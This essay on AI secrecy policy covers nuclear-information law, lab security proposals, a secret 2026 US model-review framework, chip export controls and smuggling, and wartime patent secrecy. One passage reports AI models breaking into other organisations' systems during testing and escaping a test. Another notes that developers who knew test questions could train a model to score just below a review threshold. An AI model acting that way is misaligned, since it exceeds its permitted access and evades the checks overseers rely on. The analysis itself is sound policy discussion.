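The Atomic Energy Act does not cover AI training methods, but Zhang and Henderson argue that it may already apply to some AI models. A chatbot that explains how to build a nuclear bomb may be communicating restricted data, even if it assembled the answer from public sources. In the *Progressive* case, the government argued that the danger came from combining concepts that nobody had previously disclosed together. Language models are good at combining information in this way.

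The risk is greater for developers who release their model's weights. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can filter the answers, so perhaps only an answer that gets through would count as restricted data. Anyone who downloads the weights can avoid the filter, so if people can extract nuclear secrets from an open model, its weights may be "born secret" as soon as training has put the information there. Zhang and Henderson add that developers' public warnings about nuclear risks could help the government show that the developers had reason to expect harm.

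The act could therefore block the release of an open model, but it would not stop a company from training one or using it internally. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds, because private conversations with officials may work for a few large laboratories but not for smaller developers. They also question whether controlling information is the right approach. If ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments may do better to focus on later steps towards a weapon, such as obtaining plutonium.

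### Locking down the leading laboratories

In the 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called for much tighter security at American AI laboratories, mainly to keep the American lead over China. Aschenbrenner also wanted the United States to use that lead for safety, arguing that a lead of one or two years would leave reasonable time to make superintelligence safe, while one or two months would leave none.

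Aschenbrenner thought stolen methods could help China more than smuggled chips. He roughly estimated that chip controls had tripled the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories, while American algorithmic secrets could become as valuable as having 10 to 100 times as much compute. He also estimated that algorithmic progress was roughly threefold a year, so a tenfold advantage represents about two years of progress and a hundredfold advantage about four. The estimate holds only if Chinese researchers do not discover equivalent methods themselves in that time.

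The proposed security goes well beyond what companies normally do. Researchers would need security clearances, work in rooms built for classified information, and accept constant monitoring and less freedom to leave their jobs. Data centres would have no connection to outside networks, and the National Security Agency (NSA) or a similar body would regularly try to break in to test their security. Aschenbrenner thought the key details of a breakthrough could be kept to a few dozen people at each laboratory, as quantitative trading firms do with their strategies.

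Aschenbrenner accepted that the plan might slow research by 10 percent, and that no company would want to slow down unless its competitors did too. But he argued that the country would be better off progressing at 90 percent of full speed with its secrets intact than at full speed with everything stolen. The plan is a poor fit for anyone who wants to slow AI in general, since he treats the slowdown as a drawback and tries to keep it small.

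### The case for openness

Secrecy can hide findings that people need to make AI safer. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into another organisation's systems during testing, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The firm that ran Meta's test blamed the same kind of set-up mistake that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Other developers can check their tests for this mistake only if someone tells them about it.

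A secrecy law could exempt safety research, but safety and capability findings overlap. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The method also made chatbots much more useful as products. A report on how a model escaped from a test might also help someone deliberately build a model that escapes.

Companies can keep a method secret from rivals and still disclose it to the government. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Congress in testimony published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the United States should both protect laboratories' trade secrets and monitor what the laboratories are building. Government inspectors could do some of the checking that outside researchers do now, but the public would then have to trust both the companies and the inspectors.

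One objection to secrecy is that it concentrates power. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the controls in their draft, but they think the present course is worse because, if a private company builds a superintelligence it can control, perhaps one to ten people will command the most powerful technology in the world. This is a reasonable argument for a halt, but it does not support secrecy that lets the laboratories carry on, because the same few people would continue the work with fewer outsiders watching.

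Secrecy rules in one country also cannot control research in another. Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI release models whose weights anyone can download. If a Chinese laboratory published a method that the United States had classified, the American rule would restrict only the people who obeyed it.

### The unpublished review framework of 2026

A recent dispute in Washington offers some evidence on these objections, although it concerns secret rules rather than secret research. In June 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to design a voluntary process for reviewing the most advanced models. Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.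 The order does not authorise a compulsory licensing system.

The order made the test secret but had no provision for keeping the rest of the framework secret. Agencies finished the framework by the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The White House then decided to share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Nolan's sources said the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either condition.

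According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*, the government's main argument for secrecy is that national security tests may contain classified information. This is a good reason to keep the tests themselves secret. A test of hacking ability could reveal weaknesses that nobody has fixed, and a developer who knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. A commentator in Semafor said that early access to new models could also help the government with its own cyber operations, which it would want to keep private.

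None of this explains why the unclassified parts should be secret. An official said of those parts only that the government was not obliged to "broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 groups from the left and right, including the Center for American Progress and Americans for Prosperity, asked President Trump to publish the standards and requirements in the White House's AI framework. They accepted that some portions might have to stay secret, but they worried that rules known only to the largest companies could strengthen those companies' hold on the market. In Senator Schiff's office's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), senators asked for an unclassified explanation, with a classified annex if necessary.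 Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* similarly suggests that officials could keep their tests classified but publish a simple threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face a review.

On 1 September Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. In *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group says that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products, without oversight from Congress or the public. The text of the order does not go that far, since it makes participation voluntary, but a company that wants the government's goodwill may not feel free to refuse. The government first responded to the lawsuit with 132 pages in which nearly everything of substance was blacked out, according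 to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it.

The dispute supports the fear that secrecy will extend to information that doesn't need it, since the White House withheld unclassified material. It is less clear whether the secrecy helps large companies. Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, which spares their developers a review but may lead customers to prefer closed models that the government has examined. The exclusion also covers the Chinese models that worry US officials. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the US government's "good graces", which China does not care about.

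### Slower research or closed research

According to Aschenbrenner, the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their advances by 2024, so the two years since are a rough test of secrecy. He expected a few American laboratories to pull far ahead of both China and open models unless their secrets leaked. But in August 2026, Nolan described the Chinese open-weight models as uncomfortably close to the American frontier. Still, the American laboratories kept advancing after they stopped publishing, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview shows.

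This secrecy was weak, because employees could change jobs and talk at parties, and competitors could train their models on the outputs of better ones. Aschenbrenner could fairly say that the secrets leaked because nobody adopted the security he wanted. Stricter secrecy might well hold followers back more, but it would do little to slow the laboratory that made the discovery. A laboratory working at 90 percent of full speed would take three years and four months to make three years of algorithmic progress.

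Secrecy could slow the leading laboratories more if they rely heavily on each other's ideas. As an invented example, suppose a laboratory's compute grows fivefold a year and its algorithmic efficiency threefold, so its effective compute grows fifteenfold. If half of the efficiency gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from other laboratories' ideas, losing them would reduce efficiency growth to about 1.7-fold a year, and a year's progress would take about 15 months. A government that wanted to stay ahead of China could avoid this delay by letting cleared laboratories share their methods with each other.

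University researchers and small companies would lose the most, because they rely on published methods and would be the least likely to receive clearances. They include many of the people who test models independently. The leading laboratories could keep using their newest models internally before releasing them, which Nolan notes many governance proposals have overlooked. The 2026 framework may affect this practice, since staff would reportedly have limited access to a model during the government's review, but the review lasts 30 days at most and companies can decline to take part.

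## Have chip controls slowed Chinese AI?

Chip controls can make Chinese models worse, or limit how many people use them, only by leaving Chinese developers short of compute. China very probably has much less compute than it would have had without the controls, yet its best models are only months behind the best American ones. It is harder to tell how much the shortage limits the use of AI in China, because nobody publishes good figures on it.

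### China's stock of compute

Researchers add up different chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip with half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100 counts as half an H100. Figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that by the end of 2025 Chinese companies had legally imported or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and smugglers had brought in roughly another 660,000. The total is just under 2 million, or about 9 percent of the world's roughly 22 million.

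ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a higher total of about 2.8 million, with a 90 percent range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. Its count includes compute that Chinese companies rent from Western cloud providers, which Epoch AI leaves out, and this probably explains most of the difference. A second ChinaTalk analyst also arrived at about 2.8 million by estimating how much compute China's AI services need. The match is limited support for the total, because the second analyst admitted to a good deal of guesswork and ChinaTalk is confident of its figure only to within an order of magnitude.

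The controls also reduced what Chinese buyers got for their money. Between the H20's introduction in 2024 and the American ban of April 2025, China imported almost $18 billion worth of the chip. Epoch AI counts these chips as equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. At manufacturers' prices of about $25,000 each, the same money would have bought around 720,000 H100s. Chinese buyers therefore got less than a third of the arithmetic speed that an unrestricted customer would have got, although the H20's fast memory makes it more useful for running models than this comparison suggests.

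### What Huawei can make

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to make about 1.5 million in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, while Nvidia makes 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much slower, so its output would come to about 880,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million, or 6 percent under the most favourable assumptions. It would still add almost half to the stock China had at the end of 2025.

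High-bandwidth memory is the main limit on production. Epoch AI arrived at its forecast by working out how much memory Huawei could get from each source:

| Memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower Chinese memory of a more common type | 750,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory from foreign stockpiles or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

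About a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much of this memory as China's own factories supplied in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

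In September 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis also identified memory as the coming limit. It expected Huawei to be able to make millions of chips that year, whereas Epoch AI later estimated 2025 production at 800,000.

Fabrication is the other limit. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, has no EUV machines. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei can compensate by using larger pieces of silicon or putting more pieces in one package, but larger pieces are more likely to contain a defect, and one bad part can ruin an expensive package. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

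A breakthrough in Chinese chipmaking machines could prove that forecast wrong. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites reports that a secure laboratory in Shenzhen has built an EUV machine, partly from components of old ASML models. Turning a working prototype into a machine that can run in a factory every day takes much more work, and Epoch AI does not expect Chinese EUV machines to contribute until after 2030.

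### Beijing's limits on American chips

Since January 2026, Chinese companies could in principle have bought large numbers of Nvidia's H200. Estimates of the American volume cap range from 850,000 H200s, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, to a million chips in IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so a million of them would have increased China's stock at the end of 2025 by about half and exceeded Huawei's entire 2026 production.

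Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered over two million. But Brookings' *Ball game’s over* (2026) reported in June that the Chinese authorities had not allowed domestic AI companies to buy the chips that Washington had approved. According to CSIS, the Chinese government was encouraging companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and reportedly planned to cap imports.

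Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes the debate behind this policy. Many Chinese commentators accept that imported chips would be useful but worry that Washington could cut off the supply again once Chinese developers depend on it.

China's shortage of H200-class chips in 2026 results largely from Beijing's own decision, which earlier American controls helped bring about. American rules still keep Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips out of China.

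CSIS cites a forecast from the market research firm TrendForce that Chinese chips will take half of China's AI chip market in 2026. Domestic chips can gain market share because China makes more of them or because the import limits reduce the number of foreign ones it buys. Both are happening, so the forecast is weak evidence of how much compute China has.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many AI chips were smuggled into China. It first added up the cases alleged by prosecutors and journalists, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It scaled this total up to a median of about 530,000 by assuming that investigators detect between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling. It then estimated how many dealers sell banned chips in China and how many chips each sells, which gave about 700,000. Combining the two gave an estimate of 660,000, with a 90 percent interval from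 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smugglers would have supplied most of China's AI compute.

Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the cloud company Megaspeed, make up about 90% of the alleged total, so the estimate depends heavily on how many of the chips in those cases reached China. In the Supermicro case, the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of the $2.5 billion in servers to China, though prosecutors believe most of them went there.

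A ChinaTalk analyst had earlier estimated a similar figure, 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 194,000 to 1.3 million. The estimates are not independent, because the analyst started from CNAS's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI modelled the black market in much the same way as CNAS.

SemiAnalysis has published a larger figure in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, where Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted this to "up to 1.5 million" chips, which would be right if each chip accounted for 1,000 watts. But a data centre also needs power for networking, cooling and the rest of each server. The Supermicro case involved about 80,000 chips, and Grunewald reports that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts,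 or at least 1,250 watts per chip. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would supply at most 1.2 million chips. If the mix of models was the same as in the Supermicro case, those chips would be equivalent to about 2 million H100s.

The SemiAnalysis figure is above the top of Epoch AI's range, although it covers almost another year. The firm sells the database behind the estimate and has published only some of the evidence. The main evidence in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) is a mismatch in trade statistics. China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports sending there. Much of the gap has an innocent explanation. China records where goods were made, whereas Taiwan records where it shipped them, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. The category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may export.

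The prices are more suspicious, because servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which is typical of AI servers. Nanos and colleagues value this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 a server, with eight chips each, that is about 220,000 chips, which would need less than a fifth of 1.5 gigawatts. So the public data support the claim that smuggling continued on a large scale in 2026, but not the full estimate.

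Researchers who rely on individual trade records find much less smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments from 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. Such records show smugglers' routes but probably capture only a small part of the trade.

### Megaspeed and rented chips

Grunewald describes how Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China, bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. This was generally legal. Alibaba reportedly also lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, so Alibaba came close to owning the chips it rented.

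American officials also suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips went to China. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of the chips and could not find the other 50,000. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

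Renting may give Chinese developers about as much compute as smuggling does, but estimates of its scale are even less certain. Cassia King estimates in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents from American cloud providers. The upper figure is all the compute that King thinks was available for anyone to rent, so the real amount must be well below it. Grunewald concludes that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Adding King's lowest figure to Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling gives a similar share, about 1.3 million H100-equivalents out of a total of 2.5 million.

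For the United States, rented chips are less of a loss than smuggled ones. Patel and colleagues note that Washington can monitor how Chinese laboratories use rented chips and cut off access almost at once. BIS began cutting off access with its rule of November 2026. Within weeks, Nvidia had reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. If this lasts, Chinese developers will lose much of their rented compute in 2027. But Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

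### Enforcement and location checks

American prosecutors have brought several large smuggling cases, including charges against a Supermicro co-founder in March 2026. In May, Fortune (2026) judged that enforcement had caught some of the diversion but had not stopped it. Selling the chips is not a crime in China, so the United States has to catch smugglers before the goods arrive. In most of the cases, according to Grunewald, a little-known company orders far more chips than it has an obvious use for and gets them anyway.

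Even imperfect enforcement makes smuggled chips more expensive. They can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. Leading developers may still use them. Grunewald cites Chinese financing documents suggesting that Moonshot AI rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. The servers' owner is a drone distributor, and the distributor's supplier belongs to a company that sells alcohol online. Moonshot AI contests the documents.

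The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require a way to check where advanced chips are after export. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three possible methods: inspecting data centres, having companies attest to the chips' location, and having the chips send signals.

The time a chip takes to respond to a server can reveal its rough location, because no signal travels faster than light. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so a chip that responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds can be at most 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,500 kilometres away, would need at least 25 milliseconds. The check does not need the chip's exact location, which makes it less intrusive than satellite positioning.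 However, a smuggler could disconnect the chip from the internet, and the authorities would then know that it was missing but not where it had gone.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, but he has nothing from Nvidia in writing. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed including a group of chip bills in the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

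Location checks would help most against schemes like the one alleged in the Supermicro case, in which a company outside China bought servers and passed them on to Chinese buyers. They would not affect chips that Chinese companies rent, since those chips stay where the seller expects them to be.

### How far behind the best Chinese models are

The usual way to measure the gap is to take the best open-weight model, which is currently Chinese, find the earliest closed model with the same score, and count the months between their releases. Sebastian Raschka did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) with scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about 3 months behind the best publicly available closed models. Using a similar measure, *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows that the gap shrank from nearly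 10 months in December 2024 to 2–3.5 months in mid-2026.

Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on its general index between January and May 2026. The gap in hacking ability is larger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

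| Measure | How far open models trail |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis scores (Raschka, December 2026) | about 3 months |
| General index (Epoch AI, January to May 2026) | 4 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking (Epoch AI, October 2026) | 6 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI, September 2026) | about 7 months |

The results differ partly because some tests are easier to prepare for. Developers can train a model on material similar to a well-known public test, or the questions may end up in its training data by accident. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models trailed by about four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. A score on a general index may therefore make Chinese models look closer to the frontier than they are on unfamiliar work.

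All of these comparisons leave out unreleased models. American laboratories use stronger models internally, so the gap between the best models in each country is probably larger than the published figures. But a Chinese company may also keep its best model closed, in which case the open-weight comparisons would miss it.

### Why the gap is so small

Anthropic cites an elevenfold American advantage in compute. If compute alone determined the quality of models, that advantage would put Chinese models 11 months behind, according to the delay formula with fifteenfold yearly growth. Most measures show a gap of three to seven months, so Chinese developers are making up some of the difference in other ways.

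One explanation is that Chinese developers have learned to get more out of each chip. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that scarcity probably encouraged many of these innovations, but every developer wants to save compute, so nobody knows how many would have come without scarcity. Chinese companies also publish many of their methods, which American companies can then use on more chips. Efficiency can therefore explain why Chinese models keep improving more easily than why the gap with American models closes.

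Distillation, or training on the answers of American models, explains the closing gap more directly. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this on a large scale. A company that relies on distillation can stay a few months behind with relatively few chips, but it will have trouble overtaking the leader because it needs someone else's model to copy.

A gap of a few months does not show that the controls failed. Without them, Chinese developers might have caught up or gone ahead. The published gap also reflects controls with large leaks, since smuggled and rented chips helped train some of the models. Even a short delay can mean a large difference in effective compute. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, it roughly doubles in three months and quadruples in six.

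The gap shrank by more than six months between late 2024 and mid-2026 by the Artificial Analysis measure, and supporters of the controls have a harder time explaining this trend. The United States both tightened and loosened its rules in that period, but China's import limits kept out most of the chips that the looser rules allowed. Smuggling may be part of the explanation, since it grew from about 160,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025 by Epoch AI's median estimates. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert was surprised that the leading closed models had not pulled further ahead, given how much more compute their developers had. Lambert expects them to gain an advantage from training on feedback from their users, which open-weight developers cannot easily collect.

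### Running models for many users

The chip shortage probably matters more for running models than for training a few good ones. A developer can concentrate its best chips on one training run, but serving more users takes more chips.

Huawei's memory problem is especially damaging here, because a chip needs fast memory to write answers but can read users' requests with slower memory. Huawei designed its 950PR chip, which has the slower memory, for reading requests. It reserves its scarce high-bandwidth memory for the 950DT, whose memory is two and a half times as fast, making it better at writing answers. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei can make only about 320,000 of the 950DT chips in 2026.

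Chinese executives have described a shortage of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing resources, whereas OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research. Executives have some reason to stress the shortage, since it makes their achievements look more impressive and strengthens their case for importing chips. But DeepSeek did restrict access to its service in 2025, which is consistent with a shortage.

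IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that with 100,000 H200s, DeepSeek could theoretically serve over 800 million users a month, about as many as OpenAI reported. China has the equivalent of almost 20 times that many H200s, so ordinary chatbot use cannot explain the whole shortage. China's chips are spread across many companies, which also need them for training and research, and AI agents use far more compute per user than chatbots.

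One way Chinese companies can reduce the pressure from chip controls is to publish their models' weights, so that foreign customers can run the models on their own chips. Patel and colleagues say that many American start-ups rely on Chinese models, which therefore reach more users than China's own compute could serve. But a company earns little from a model that others run, and Lambert argues that only real revenue will attract the investment developers need to keep up.

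Chinese companies can also move work to Chinese chips. Hugging Face reported in October 2025 that companies had begun to run strong open-weight models on chips from Huawei and Cambricon, and to train some models on domestic chips. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, now claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham examines this claim in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. If those chips perform like the average Huawei chip of 2026, the cluster equals about 29,000 H100s. That is enough to train a serious model, but about a tenth of the 280,000 H200s that IAPS says would have matched xAI's Colossus 2 data centre in March 2026.

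### China without the controls

Researchers can estimate how much the controls slowed China only by making assumptions about what Chinese companies would have bought and built without them. No other country is a good comparison, because none has both China's resources and free access to chips.

Nvidia's sales before the controls took full effect allow a rough estimate of how much the controls have slowed Chinese AI. Nvidia told investors in 2023 that China and other restricted countries had usually provided 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre revenue. If Chinese companies had acquired a fifth of the world's AI compute, they would have had about 4.4 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, instead of just under 2 million. That difference equals about four months of progress if effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and more than seven months if it grows fourfold.

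This estimate could be too high, because American companies increased their spending so quickly that China's share would probably have fallen anyway. Chinese companies also made up for part of the loss by renting chips abroad. But the estimate could just as well be too low, since it ignores the controls on manufacturing. Without those controls, Huawei could have had TSMC make its chips and could have bought as much Korean memory as it needed.

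The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that with no chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China, depending on which number format is used to compare the chips. In a separate analysis, IFP estimates that the US advantage would be 31 times without exports, but less than four times if Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a reduced version of its Blackwell chip. These figures show how much is at stake in a decision to sell, but the scenarios without exports assume perfect enforcement and the scenario with sales assumes willing Chinese buyers, neither of which existed in 2026.

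The two think tanks disagree about how the controls affect China's chip industry. IFP argues that American sales would add to China's compute without displacing domestic chips, because Huawei cannot meet demand and Beijing will make companies buy Chinese chips anyway. CSIS, like Castro, argues that the threat of losing foreign supplies persuaded companies to buy Chinese chips after decades of government pressure had largely failed to.

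CSIS's best evidence concerns chipmaking machines. Chinese firms supplied 10 to 15 percent of their home market before the controls tightened. Their share rose from 25 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025, above the government's 30 percent target. The timing suggests that the controls helped these firms, but China has also put an estimated $150 billion of public money into the industry since 2014. Many of the gains are in machines for older kinds of chip. Domestic suppliers met about 30 percent of China's overall demand for chips in 2025, far below the official target of 70 percent.

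CSIS also notes that China's chip output fell by 9.8 percent in 2022 following the controls. But the main controls came only in October of that year, so they can hardly have caused most of the fall.

So far, the controls have almost certainly cost China more chips in lost imports than they have added in domestic production. By the rough estimate above, China was short about 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Even if the controls were responsible for every chip Huawei makes in 2026, those chips would cover only about a third of that shortfall. The controls also give Chinese toolmakers and memory makers customers they would not otherwise have had. If that helps them learn to make advanced chips in large numbers, the balance could shift in the 2030s.

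## Does compulsory secrecy slow invention?

Compulsory secrecy leads other inventors to build less on the hidden invention. The evidence that it slows a whole field is much weaker. Both conclusions come from studies of American secrecy orders on weapons, radar, chemicals and similar technologies. AI differs because its leading laboratories already keep many methods secret by choice.

### The wartime programme

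Between July 1940 and the end of the Second World War, the US patent office sealed about 11,200 applications, roughly one in 25 filed. From 2005 to 2015, the rate was about one in 5,000. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used the wartime programme to measure how secrecy affects inventors and people who might have built on their work.

Examiners forwarded applications related to national defence to reviewers from four agencies. One reviewer recalled asking whether the invention bore directly on the war effort and whether it could help the enemy. A single recommendation for secrecy was enough to seal an application, and the inventor could not appeal. At the peak, the patent office sealed more than a quarter of applications in computing and communications, a category that included radar. Over the whole war, it sealed 45 percent of those in cryptography.

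Nearly all the orders ended on 30 November 1945, when a general order lifted them unless an agency asked for an exception. By the end of the year fewer than 800 remained, mostly on nuclear energy. Gross identified about three-quarters of the sealed applications in government archives and left out those from the Manhattan Project, which stayed secret longer.

Reviewers chose important inventions to seal. Later patents cited the sealed ones about one and a half times as often as others of the same type and year. A simple comparison of sealed and public patents would therefore be misleading, so Gross compared firms that had many applications sealed with firms that had few, and inventions that stayed secret for years with those that stayed secret for months.

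### Firms that left their fields

For each firm and technology field, Gross calculated the share of the firm's wartime patent applications that the patent office had sealed. He then checked whether the firm filed any patents in that field in five-year periods before and after the war. The sample contained only firms that had patented in the field before 1940 and had received at least one secrecy order there.

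The table shows how much less likely a firm was to patent in a field if the patent office had sealed all the firm's applications there rather than almost none. The figures are in percentage points, relative to 1930–34.

| | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | −27 | −30 | −25 |
| Firms without war research contracts | −40 | −38 | −26 |
| Firms with war research contracts | +12 | +9 | +3 |
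| Small firms (fewer than 20 patents before 1940) | −67 | −65 | −40 |
| Large firms | −22 | −18 | −18 |

The results for contractors and large firms are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Contractors still had the government as a customer while their inventions were secret. A small firm without a contract might have had nothing to sell, and some of these firms stopped patenting.

The estimates are least reliable for the most vulnerable firms, those that specialised in one field and later had many applications sealed. Gross's appendix shows that even before any secrecy orders existed, these firms were much less likely to patent in 1935–39 than in 1930–34, so some of their later decline may have had another cause.

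Patent records cannot show whether a firm stopped inventing or only stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks many firms cut back their research. If they had just switched to trade secrets, he argues, large firms should have reacted more strongly than small ones, and they did not. This inference is reasonable but indirect. Officials who met in August 1945 to wind up the programme worried instead that secrecy in peacetime would lead inventors to hide their work.

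The effect lasted for at least 15 years after most orders had ended. Gross suggests that firms found it expensive to return to their old fields after hiring staff and building laboratories for new ones. Under the Invention Secrecy Act, the government could also seal a returning firm's applications again.

### Inventions that fewer people built on

Because most orders ended on the same day, an application from 1940 stayed hidden much longer than one from 1945. Secrecy delayed the average patent by about two and a half years if its owner applied in 1940, and by no clear amount if the owner applied in 1945. Gross compared sealed patents with similar public ones from the same year, then measured how the difference changed during the war:

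effect of shorter secrecy = (sealed − public, 1945) − (sealed − public, 1940).

The outcome was whether any later patent cited the invention by 1979, which happened for 86 percent of patents. Among owners without war research contracts, sealed patents from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely to be cited than comparable public ones, while sealed patents from 1945 were 6.4 points more likely. The 12.9-point difference means that shorter secrecy raised the chance of a citation by about 15 percent.

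Contractors' patents showed no such effect, and neither did all patents combined. The finding therefore depends on a subgroup, though Gross plausibly suggests that contractors were unaffected because they could get permission to share secret inventions with each other. Two checks support him: patents that reviewers had considered but left public showed no similar pattern, and secrecy did not change how often owners cited their own inventions, which they already knew about.

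Most of the missing citations would have come from inventions that followed three or four years after the original. The gap then faded, so inventors seem to have lost several years of follow-on work rather than forgotten the ideas. The data are incomplete for the early years because the patent office only began printing citations in February 1947. Gross also traced new technical words through the titles of later patents, which avoids this problem, and found a similar pattern.

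### Du Pont's catalogues and words in print

To see whether secrecy kept products off the market, Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in the titles of wartime patent applications.

| Du Pont catalogue | Terms from sealed patents (of 45) | Other terms (of 527) |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 2 | 40 |
| 1944 | 0 | 50 |
| 1946 | 1 | 59 |
| 1949 | 3 | 61 |
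| 1955–56 | 6 | 81 |

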